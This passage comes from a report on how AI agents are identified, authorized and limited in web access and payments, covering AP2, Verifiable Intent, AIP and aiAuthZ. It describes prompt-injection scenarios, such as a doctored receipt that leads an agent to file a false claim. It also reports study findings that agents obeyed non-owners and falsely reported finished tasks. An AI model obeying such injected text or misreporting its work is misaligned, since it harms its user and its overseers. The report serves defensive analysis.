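The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity accessed them. The court said the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case continues in the district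 court.

The ruling decides who "accesses" a website under the CFAA and a similar California law. It doesn't give agents a general right to hide what they are. It also depends on Comet's design, in which the browser runs on the user's own machine. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first by a federal appeals court on how such laws apply to agents, and advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other people's sites. Ana's expenses agent makes that kind of connection, from her employer's cloud to the hotel, so the ruling may not protect her employer.

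Amazon can still try to recognise agents by fingerprinting, which looks for characteristic traces in their traffic and behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studies this method for web agents. A user-agent string would have helped Amazon only as long as Perplexity sent it honestly. A Web Bot Auth signature would be much harder to forge, but Perplexity could leave it out. Operators who expect their agents to be banned have little reason to sign, unless a law or contract requires it or sites treat unsigned agents worse.

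### Tracking and exclusion

Flanagan gives examples of what sites could learn by tracking people through their agents, such as that someone uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to look for a new contract without telling current clients. A request can also reveal more than a page visit. For example, it might show that a traveller needs a flight that suits a medical condition and arrives in time for a job interview.

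Meunier and Major reply that a key should represent a company or a role, not a person. If 10,000 employees' agents sign with the same key, the hotel learns from the signature only which company the employee works for. That matters little at a site where Ana has signed in, but on a price comparison site she would otherwise use anonymously, it reveals that somebody at her company is planning a trip to Lisbon. A person who runs an agent from her own domain has less protection, since that domain may identify her on every site the agent visits. She can move to a new domain, but she loses any good reputation attached to the old one.

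A shared key also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If one of the 10,000 agents misbehaves, the hotel can use the signature to block all of them or none. The employer could keep a private record of which agent sent each request and act on the hotel's complaints. For companies, this is probably the best compromise, though the hotel has to trust the employer to follow up.

The other objection is that large sites could use signatures to admit a few big operators and turn everyone else away. They may have a commercial reason. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement. A shop that sells advertising might therefore exclude agents that behave well.

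Meunier and Major's design lets anyone with a domain identify an agent cheaply by publishing a key, without asking permission, whereas dedicated internet addresses cost money and take expertise to set up. But a valid signature from an unknown domain gives the hotel no particular reason to let the agent in. The draft leaves that decision to each site, and many will probably use lists kept by companies such as Cloudflare. A small operator would then need to get onto those lists as well as publish a key.

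The draft also says that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated or has something to hide, but it can't stop sites from turning unsigned visitors away. Flanagan advises sites to ask first what problem they want to solve, because they may not need to identify the agent at all. If the hotel is worried about overload, it can limit requests from each account. If it's worried about fraudulent bookings, it needs to know whether Ana agreed to them, which it can't learn from the name of her agent.

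## Signed user instructions in AP2 and Verifiable Intent

Ana's agent can present a valid certificate, access token and request signature and still book a hotel room she never asked for. Payment companies have gone furthest in addressing this problem, because someone has to bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong, and it is hard to decide who if nobody can show what the buyer told her agent. The two main proposals are Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. In both, the user approves an instruction with limits, someone signs it, and the companies that handle the purchase check that it matches the instruction.

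### FIDO's two working groups

Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the industry group behind passkeys. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new working group on agents and a related task for its existing payments group:

| Working group | Led by members from | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Authentication | CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (chairs); Amazon, Google and Okta (vice-chairs) | How users delegate to agents, and how services tell a user's actions from an agent's |
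| Payments | Mastercard and Visa (chairs) | Specifications for purchases that agents make |

FIDO wants to let users authorize an agent by a phishing-resistant method and let services verify that the agent is acting for that user within set limits. It also wants agents to make payments within boundaries the user controls. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* adds that an agent should be able to sign in without holding the user's credentials, and that users should be able to revoke its access. Ana would then no longer have to choose between giving the agent her password and lending it her session.

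Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates agents, merchants and payment firms, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves what the user approved. The two overlap considerably because both use signed instructions with limits.

In August 2026 NIST said that authenticators that bind an agent to its user were at an early stage, and that still seems right. Mostly drafts and plans have appeared since then. AP2 is at version 0.2 and Verifiable Intent at 0.1, and FIDO's groups are supposed to develop both further.

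### What Ana signs, and with which key

AP2 calls a signed instruction a mandate. At its launch in September 2025, it had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 has two types. The checkout mandate covers what Ana is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider, the wallet or bank that supplies her card details.

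Either mandate can be closed, meaning that it authorizes one finished checkout, or open, meaning that it sets limits for a later one.

Ana approves mandates on a screen that no language model controls, which AP2 calls a trusted surface. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The agent may draft a mandate, but ordinary program code must display it, obtain Ana's approval, such as a fingerprint, and have it signed.

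The key that signs isn't always Ana's. AP2 allows two arrangements:

- Ana holds a digital credential tied to a key on her device, from an issuer that merchants and payment firms trust. She can use it with many different agents. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, drafted a format for such payment credentials and took comments on it until 23 July, as Biometric Update reported.
- The company that provides the agent signs with its own key after its app has asked Ana. She needs no credential, but every merchant and payment firm must decide which providers to believe.

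Under the provider arrangement, the signature shows only that the provider vouches for Ana's approval. AP2's documentation has examples of both arrangements, but the full samples of its checkout and payment mandates carry a provider's signature. The documentation mentions passkeys as another possible basis, although an ordinary passkey signature doesn't cover the text of a purchase.

Verifiable Intent always uses a key on the user's device. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain in which each layer names the key that may sign the next:

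| Layer | Who signs | Content | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | Ana's email address, the last four digits of her card, and her device's public key | About a year |
| 2, if Ana is present | Ana's device | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, if Ana is absent | Ana's device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, only if Ana is absent | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final cart, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

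Anyone checking a purchase starts from a credential provider it trusts and works down, much as a service does with a chain of certificates.

### When Ana approves the purchase herself

Suppose the expenses agent is also allowed to buy train tickets, and Ana is at her desk when it finds one for €84 at rail.example. Under AP2:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the ticket and the price.
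2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains *h* = SHA-256(signed checkout), which ties them to this cart and to each other.
3. The trusted surface shows Ana the purchase. She approves it with a fingerprint, and the surface has both mandates signed.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant.
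6. The merchant verifies the signature and confirms that *h* matches its current checkout.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the same checkout and takes the payment.
8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the merchant raises the price after Ana approves, the new checkout has a different hash, so the old mandate doesn't match it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2, the checkout mandate also contains the merchant's signature on the terms. According to UCP, the signature on the mandate covers the merchant's signature too, so neither side can plausibly claim later that the offer was different.

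The bank can still ask for its own check, such as a confirmation in its app. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary shop page could often replace this whole procedure, because Ana sees the final price anyway. The mandates matter more when she isn't present for the purchase.

### When Ana is away

On Monday Ana tells the agent to buy a train ticket for up to €120 before Friday, and then goes into meetings. Her open payment mandate might contain the following, with some values shortened:

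```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 12000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "rail-01", "name": "Rail Example",
                    "website": "https://rail.example" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "Tq81..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "x": "Zk3v...", "y": "p0Wd..." } },
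  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796943600
}
```

The maximum is in cents. The mandate expires at the end of Thursday 10 December, at midnight Central European Time. The `cnf` field holds the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. The reference ties the payment to an open checkout mandate, which can limit the merchants and the items.

In AP2, Ana can also restrict which cards the agent uses, when the payment happens, how often the agent may repeat it, and how much it may spend in total.

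Later the agent finds the €84 ticket and goes on without her:

1. The merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for €84 and signs them with its own key. Each includes a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
3. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It verifies both signatures and tests the payment against every limit, for example that 8,400 ≤ 12,000. If all the tests pass, it issues the token.
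4. The merchant makes the same kind of check on the two checkout mandates.
5. The payment processor verifies the payment mandates again and takes the payment.

A company that doesn't recognise one of the limits must treat that limit as failed. It can then return an error to ask the agent to bring Ana back for direct approval. A merchant can also require her direct approval when her request is too vague to match to a product.

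Ana can keep most of the instruction private. The open mandate replaces some details with salted hashes, and the agent reveals only the details that each company needs. If she had allowed three rail companies, the one that sold the ticket would see its own name but not the other two. The merchant also doesn't need to see the €120 limit, and if it did, it would be tempted to offer her a €119 ticket. But AP2 lets a merchant act as its own payment processor, and a merchant that does so would see the limit.

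Version 0.2 is inconsistent about the units for amounts. The definition of the amount limit calls for cents, and the sample mandates follow it, but an example beside the definition uses "100.50", and the example of a total budget is in whole dollars. Software that read Ana's limit of 12000 as euros instead of cents would let the agent spend a hundred times what she allowed.

By "before Friday", Ana may have meant that she has to travel before Friday, but the expiry date only limits when the agent may buy. AP2's item limit works with product identifiers, and a ticket for a particular train may not have one until the agent searches for fares. In Verifiable Intent, software enforces limits on the amount, payee and merchant, while details such as a product's name or size are only informative, and a travel date might well be treated the same way.

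### Four purchases under one instruction

The table compares Ana's signed limits with her direct approval of a finished checkout. In both cases the merchant and the payment firms follow AP2's rules.

| What the agent tries | Ana set limits in advance | Ana approves the final checkout |
|---|---|---|
| A €140 fare | The credential provider refuses | Ana sees the price and can refuse |
| A second €84 ticket | Each purchase passes by itself, so someone has to remember the first | The agent has to ask her again |
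| A different payee | The credential provider refuses, if Ana limited the payees | Ana sees the other name, if she looks |
| A slow €118 train when a direct one costs €84 | Everyone accepts it | Everyone accepts it if she does |

The €140 fare is the easy case. The agent can't raise the limit in the open mandate from 12000 to 14000 without breaking the signature. It can sign a closed mandate for €140, but the payment then fails the check against the limit. The rail company may not notice the problem, since AP2 puts the price limit in the payment mandate and not in the one for the merchant.

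The second ticket is much harder to stop. On Tuesday the agent can use the same open mandate for another €84 ticket, and the signatures, key, payee and amount are all correct again. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed, but a hijacked agent might ignore this rule.

AP2 suggests having ordinary program code control the signing key and check each mandate before signing. However, AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which would mean the model, responsible for avoiding double signing. This is probably a mistake. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors *may* reject a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to for an ordinary one-off mandate. If Ana had allowed two cards from different providers, each provider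 might see only one of the purchases.

Suppose next that a malicious email contains an instruction to pay tickets.example instead. The payee list would block this payment, but the list is optional, and without it the agent could pay any merchant that accepts the mandate. AP2's standard limits also don't cover who receives the ticket. A payment to rail.example for a permitted €84 fare would pass even if the agent bought the ticket in a stranger's name. AP2 lets others define new kinds of limit, so a rail company could add one for the passenger's name.

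No signature catches the slow train. AP2's answer is that the limits cap the damage even when the model chooses badly. For Ana, the cap is

€120 × the number of purchases that go through,

so it is firm only if someone reliably stops the second ticket.

An instruction can also be out of date by the time the agent uses it. In *Verifiable Intent*, an individual internet draft, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) point out that Verifiable Intent's limits describe the transaction but not the conditions around it, such as whether a venue is open. They propose another family of limits to cover these conditions. Ana could then allow the agent to buy a ticket only if the train is running, though someone trustworthy would have to confirm that it is.

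### Keeping count across purchases

EMVCo, which drafted the payment credential format, has proposed a way to keep track of an agent's earlier purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases stay within the limit, but the fourth takes the total over it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

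A shop can't catch this from the signed instruction alone, because the instruction doesn't change when the agent spends money elsewhere. EMVCo therefore proposes "Intent Services", a shared record that the companies in a payment can consult and update. EMVCo describes this record as a complement to cryptographic proofs such as Verifiable Intent. In Ana's case, a shop checking the record on Tuesday could see that the agent had already used her permission to buy a ticket on Monday.

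EMVCo published the draft on 1 September 2026 and accepted comments until the end of the month. Nobody has to adopt it yet. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo may also develop ways to identify an agent and to mark a payment as coming from one.

A shared record would also make it easier to withdraw a mandate. AP2 says the agent's software should let users manage their active mandates, but it leaves management through an external trusted surface for later. If Ana stops trusting the agent, she may not trust it to delete her mandate either. She could ask her bank to block the card, but that would also stop her own purchases. With a shared record, she could cancel just that mandate, and every company that checked the record would know.

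### Whether Ana understands what she signs

The agent drafts the limits meant to restrain it. A hijacked agent could write €1,200 where Ana said €120, or leave out the list of payees. The trusted surface would display the draft correctly, but Ana would have to spot the mistake, and a missing limit is easier to overlook than a wrong number. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had already identified mandate spoofing and coercion of the agent as weaknesses in AP2's first version.

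AP2 requires the agent to state its interpretation of Ana's request, and Ana to confirm it. This should catch honest misunderstandings, but it helps less against a hijacked agent, which can describe one purchase in the chat and put another in the draft. The trusted surface could do more, for instance by refusing any instruction that lacks a payee and an expiry date, or by showing "any shop, any number of times" in large type. AP2's documentation reports no tests of how well people understand the limits they approve.

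Even a careful design can prove only that Ana approved the text, but the other parties to a dispute may benefit from claiming that it proves more. AP2 describes its records as non-repudiable, meaning that the signer can't credibly deny having signed. If the agent buys the slow €118 train, the merchant can produce Ana's signature and refuse a refund. The same signature protects her if the agent buys the €140 fare. Without it, her only evidence might be a chat log that belongs to the agent's provider. Ana is probably better off signing a precise limit than signing none, but signing a vague one probably leaves her worse off.

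The signature's weight in a dispute will depend on rules that both specifications leave out of scope. A sensible rule would let the signature settle whether a purchase was within the limits, without taking away any other right to a refund. In practice, the bank may hold the payment mandate, but the contents of the cart are in the checkout mandate, which AP2 has no automatic way to retrieve from the merchant or the agent.

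If the agent's provider signs Ana's approval, it has a conflict of interest in a dispute over its agent's mistake. A key on her own device avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer Verifiable Intent's arrangement or AP2's user credential.

### The card networks' influence

Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group, and Mastercard maintains the published draft of Verifiable Intent. EMVCo belongs to American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. The card networks could therefore shape the form of the instruction, the shared record of its use and the rules for disputes about it.

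The main reply is that anyone can read and implement both specifications, and Verifiable Intent's licence also lets others change the code. AP2 started with cards, but support for bank transfers is planned, and it has samples for payments in digital currency. Google says that giving AP2 to FIDO will keep it open and independent of any platform. But only FIDO members can take part directly in the working groups, so a small shop that isn't a member can read the rules but has no direct say in them.

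PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* left open whether one company's framework could become the industry's standard. Worldpay, which processes card payments for merchants, argues that this layer must have no owner, like the HTTPS standard that secures websites. Worldpay has an interest in this, since a standard controlled by the card networks would give them more power over processors. The HTTPS comparison fits the signature format better than the running total of spending. A browser can check a website's certificate without a shared record of earlier visits, but the $300 grocery limit requires someone to keep a record of purchases, and whoever keeps it will have influence even if the format is free.

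*EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO and WE BUILD, a consortium working on digital wallets, see the European Union's identity wallets as a foundation for purchases by agents. If merchants accepted instructions signed through such a wallet, the credential behind Ana's key wouldn't have to come from a card company, though the payment would still go through whichever network she used.

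The networks also have to make their own systems work together. Ant International, a payments company, was working with Visa and Mastercard on this in September (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Until they succeed, merchants may have to check several kinds of instruction.

### Evidence from live use

Agents have made real card payments, but those payments aren't evidence that signed limits work. Shortly before Verifiable Intent appeared in March 2026, the Spanish bank Santander completed a live agent purchase through Mastercard's Agent Pay. That payment included no proof that the account holder had authorized the particular purchase. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promised to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay in the following months. The sample agents in AP2's documentation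 use mock payment companies.

Neither Google's documentation nor Mastercard's launch material reports how often limits stop a bad purchase, how often they block a good one, or who wins the disputes. Those figures would settle most of these arguments.

In a PYMNTS survey, 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorize payments. Mastercard (2026) likewise sees a lack of confidence in delegation as a bigger obstacle to adoption than limits on technical capability. Enforceable limits may win over some hesitant consumers, but they won't help those who worry that the agent will buy the wrong thing.

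## Two prototypes that limit what an authenticated agent can do

The doctored hotel receipt described earlier can make Ana's expenses agent file a €900 claim for a stay that never happened. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because the certificate, access token and signature are all valid.

Two research prototypes from 2026 try to limit the damage at this point, without trying to detect the hidden instructions. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets each agent in a chain pass on only part of its rights. aiAuthZ checks every tool call on a machine that the agent doesn't control.

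### The confused deputy

Ana's agent is a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

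Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own special permission, and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't give one to the compiler.

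Capabilities help less with the expenses agent, because a false expense claim needs the same permission as a true one. The agent's authority comes from Ana, but anyone who sends her mail can influence how the agent uses that authority. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" because they don't separate instructions from data. It recommends limiting a system's actions with ordinary code instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack.

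Common agent software often leaves this code to the operator. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all of them let the operator choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. If an agent is allowed to issue refunds, the model also chooses the amount and the recipient.

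The problem can get worse when agents delegate work to each other. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, which requires only read access. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

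### How AIP narrows an agent's rights

AIP, which Prakash published in March 2026, puts such restrictions in the token itself. The token is a chain of signed blocks, and an agent adds a block when it hands work to another agent. AIP builds on Biscuit, an existing token format that links the signatures so that any change to an earlier block can be detected.

Suppose Ana's employer divides the work among three agents. The expenses agent asks a receipt reader to go through her mail, and the receipt reader asks a currency agent to convert a hotel bill from Swiss francs:

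| Block | Signed by | Given to | Permitted tools | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The employer's system | Expenses agent | Read mail, look up exchange rates, create claims | $5.00 | 09:30 |
| 1 | Expenses agent | Receipt reader | Read mail, look up exchange rates | $0.50 | 09:15 |
| 2 | Receipt reader | Currency agent | Look up exchange rates | $0.10 | 09:05 |

The spending limit applies to the cost of the agents' work, not to Ana's claims. Block 0 also limits the number of handovers, by default to three. When the currency agent contacts an exchange-rate service, the service checks the whole chain:

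1. It fetches the public key of the employer's system from an address on the employer's domain.
2. It verifies the signature on every block.
3. It confirms that the token hasn't expired, that the chain isn't too long, and that each handover states a purpose.
4. It tests the request against the restrictions in every block and refuses if any of them fails.

If *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of tools in the three blocks, the currency agent's permissions are

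*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ = {look up exchange rates}.

If the receipt reader wrote "create claims" into block 2, the service would reject the token, because block 1 doesn't include that right.

An AIP agent can narrow its own token without contacting any server, whereas OAuth token exchange requires the agent to ask an authorization server for each narrower token. This makes it harder to revoke an AIP token early. AIP's first version relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour, and no reference implementation checks a revocation list. Someone who copies a token may also be able to replay it until it expires, unless the connection provides extra protection.

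### The malicious receipt in a chain of agents

The hotel receipt now reaches the receipt reader. If the reader tries to file the €900 claim, the accounting service refuses, because block 1 doesn't allow the reader to create claims. But the reader reports its results to the expenses agent, and it can report a €900 hotel stay. The expenses agent may then file the claim with its own, wider rights. AIP stops the reader from filing the claim itself, but not from passing false information back up the chain.

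Some of AIP's other limits are weaker than they look. The spending limit applies to each token and isn't a running balance. The expenses agent could give 20 receipt readers a $0.50 limit each, and together they could spend $10, twice the expenses agent's own limit, unless other software adds up the costs. Every handover must state a purpose, but the service checks only that the field isn't empty. An agent can also add a signed report of its finished work, but the signature shows only who wrote the report, not whether it's true.

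Prakash recommends a simple rule set covering the tool, spending limit, number of handovers and expiry time. A maximum of €200 per claim would need a more complex rule. AIP offers two richer rule sets, but the most powerful one gives attackers more scope to overload the service with complicated rules, so AIP caps evaluation at 1,000 steps.

AIP is also an individual internet draft, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026), which reached version 01 on 19 August. A different draft with the same title proposes a system based on decentralized identifiers.

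### What the AIP tests measured

Prakash measured the added delay on one computer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifying a token for one agent | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Verifying a chain with five handovers | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Extra time for a tool call over a local connection | About 0.2 ms |
| Extra time for a task with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |

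In the last result, an average over only ten runs, AIP accounted for 0.086% of the total time. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. These figures are good evidence that the checks themselves are fast, but they exclude the delays of a real network between companies.

The security test ran six attacks 100 times each, including widening a token's permissions, using it after expiry, and handing work on too many times. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Checks on ordinary signed tokens rejected 400, missing only excessive handovers and handovers without a stated purpose. Those tokens have no rules on either point, so the difference reflects AIP's additional rules and does not show that it resists a more skilful attacker.

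None of the six attacks tried to deceive a model, so the test is fair evidence that the software enforces its own rules but shows almost nothing about what a deceived agent would do with valid rights. Prakash also hasn't compared AIP with a working OAuth system, and lists this as a next step.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tested a related design that also ties each narrower token to the identity of the agent that receives it. In 2,000 random simulations, an attacker who took over an agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The simulation gave each agent a very narrow task, and real tasks may need wider rights. It also counted the actions an attacker could reach without measuring how harmful they were, and for Ana the one action that matters is creating a claim.

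### How aiAuthZ ties an action to a person

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so it can't read or change the rules there. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway, which uses it to establish whom the agent is working for:

1. Ana writes "File my November receipts". Her software computes *t* = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, *m*), where *k* is her key and *m* contains her user ID, the session, a hash of her message, a single-use number and the time. HMAC is a checksum that only someone with the key can compute.
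2. The gateway repeats the calculation and compares the results. It also rejects messages that reuse a number or whose time is more than five minutes off.
3. It links the session to Ana and records her message as the active one for a limited time.
4. When the agent calls a tool, its software includes the ID of the active message.
5. The gateway checks whether Ana's role allows the tool, whether the call's arguments follow the rules, and whether there have been too many calls. Arguments are details such as a file path, a web address or a recipient.
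6. It allows or refuses the call and records the decision in a log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later edits are detectable.

Suppose a colleague tells the agent that Ana has approved a change to her bank details. The message carries the colleague's signature, so the gateway applies the colleague's rights regardless of the message's content. If the message arrives in Ana's session, the gateway rejects it.

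The hotel receipt is harder to handle because the agent reads it while carrying out Ana's own request. The gateway receives a call made with her authority, and only the argument rules and the limit on calls can stop it. The prototype's argument rules cover file paths, web addresses, recipients and file sizes, so a €200 limit on claims would need a new kind of rule. ScopeGate, a similar prototype by Mellafe Zuvic, already has a limit on amounts.

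The gateway can check only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their own file, shell and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The best protection is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials to use.

### What the receipt proves

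The gateway issues a signed QR code as a receipt for every message it accepts. The receipt identifies the user and the message and includes a hash of the message text. Kodathala tested 25 receipts in each of eight conditions, including screenshots, cropping and heavy image compression. On average, 94% of the receipts could still be verified, and none of 25 receipts made with a wrong key passed.

The receipt covers Ana's message but not the agent's tool calls, so it can show that she asked the agent to file her November receipts but not that she wanted the €900 claim. The gateway also holds a copy of Ana's key and could create a receipt without her, so an outsider has to trust whoever runs the gateway. Signing with a private key on Ana's own device, as in Verifiable Intent, would avoid this weakness.

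### Fifteen models and eight attacks

Kodathala based the attacks on *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners or accepted a false claim to be the owner. Others reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

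Kodathala turned these incidents into eight scenarios and ran each five times on 15 models. If a model made the dangerous tool call even once, it failed that scenario. Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused in only three, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused in four. Qwen3 Max refused in one of the four scenarios it completed. Overall, 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario produced a dangerous call.

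With the gateway in place, none of these calls reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this was expected, since the test identified the caller to the gateway as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The test does usefully show that the result no longer depends on the choice of model.

A content-safety classifier, which looks for harmful text, flagged only four of the eight attacks. The other four read like ordinary requests and were attacks only because the person had no right to make them. The same polite request to forward a file could come from the owner or from a stranger trying to steal it, and the classifier has no information about who sent it. Eight prompts are too few to estimate how often a classifier would miss such attacks in general.

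The gateway took at most 0.03 ms to decide, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond. That figure for the gateway seems to exclude the network trip to it, which would probably take longer than the decision.

### The comparison with other designs

Kodathala also compared aiAuthZ with two other designs on nine incidents from the same study. One was modelled on AIP and the other on the Open Agent Passport, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes as a signed list of an agent's permissions that software checks before each tool call.

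| Design | Incidents blocked | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | 9 of 9 | The user's identity and role, the arguments and the number of calls |
| Modelled on the Open Agent Passport | 4 of 9 | The arguments, but not who sent each message |
| Modelled on AIP | 0 of 9 | The chain of delegation, but not the arguments |

The passport design missed five incidents, all of which involved someone posing as an authorized user. Because the design did not identify who sent a message, it had to allow the tool for everyone or for no one.

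These scores don't rank the original systems, because Kodathala rebuilt simplified versions of both instead of running their code. AIP can withhold a tool, so a score of zero presumably means the simulated tokens allowed every tool the attacks needed. Kodathala says delegation tokens are meant to work alongside a policy engine. The comparison also mostly tests what the rules would allow. In three of the nine incidents, none of the six models Kodathala tried made the dangerous call.

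### The test closest to Ana's case

In most of these incidents, the attacker was someone other than the agent's owner. Kodathala also used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. As with the hotel receipt, the agent is working for its real user, so checking the user's identity doesn't stop the attack.

The gateway's main rule for these tasks allowed payments only to a list of known recipients. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and password changes. Kodathala notes that any program with the same list would have blocked them too. On Gemini 3 Flash, a different defence, which marks untrusted text for the model, let two of 20 attacks succeed.

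Even without a defence, however, neither model let an attack succeed, so the gateway had little room to improve on them. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. If Ana's employer accepted receipts only from known hotels, the agent would have the same problem whenever she stayed somewhere new.

### Attackers who adapt or compete for money

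A good test of a defence should let attackers learn from their failures. Neither the AIP tests nor the main aiAuthZ tests did this, but two related studies came closer:

| Study | Who wrote the attacks | Whether the attackers adapted | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | Prakash | No | Scripted attacks on tokens |
| aiAuthZ, main test | Kodathala, from incidents in *Agents of Chaos* | No | Models with access to dangerous tools |
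| ScopeGate | Mellafe Zuvic and an attacking model | Yes, for 40 rounds | Simulated payments |
| APort Vault | Contestants competing for prizes | During the contest, but not in the later replay | A simulated bank |

In the ScopeGate test, Mellafe Zuvic gave an attacking model the reason for each refusal so that it could try something else. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Fixed rules are predictable, but the program that applies them can still contain mistakes. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted an amount that wasn't a valid number, a fault that Mellafe Zuvic's own tests found.

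*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest on 14 models. At the three levels with restricted recipients, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With a check before each payment, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and the check still allowed permitted payments in 25,370 of them.

There were far fewer independent attacks than runs. One contestant's session produced 67 of the 140 failures. Allowing for this, Uchibeke puts the upper limit on the failure rate with the check in place at 0.38% per session. The attackers also wrote their messages before the replay, so they couldn't adapt them to these models.

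In an earlier result from the contest, Uchibeke reported that all 879 attempts at the hardest level had failed, with a $5,000 prize on offer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent at that level had no permission to pay anyone, so the check would have blocked any payment, however clever the attack.

The people who built these systems also tested them. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the passport software, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a similar product. Kodathala and Uchibeke have released data and code, which makes their results easier to check.

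### Harm within the permitted limits

Suppose the false receipt is for €180 instead of €900. The claim is below Ana's €200 limit, names her usual account and uses a permission she gave the agent, so AIP and aiAuthZ would both accept it. Prakash lists misuse of an agent's granted rights among the problems AIP doesn't address, and Kodathala warns that a series of permitted calls can together cause harm. If the rules allow ten claims a day, the agent could file up to €2,000 in false claims a day.

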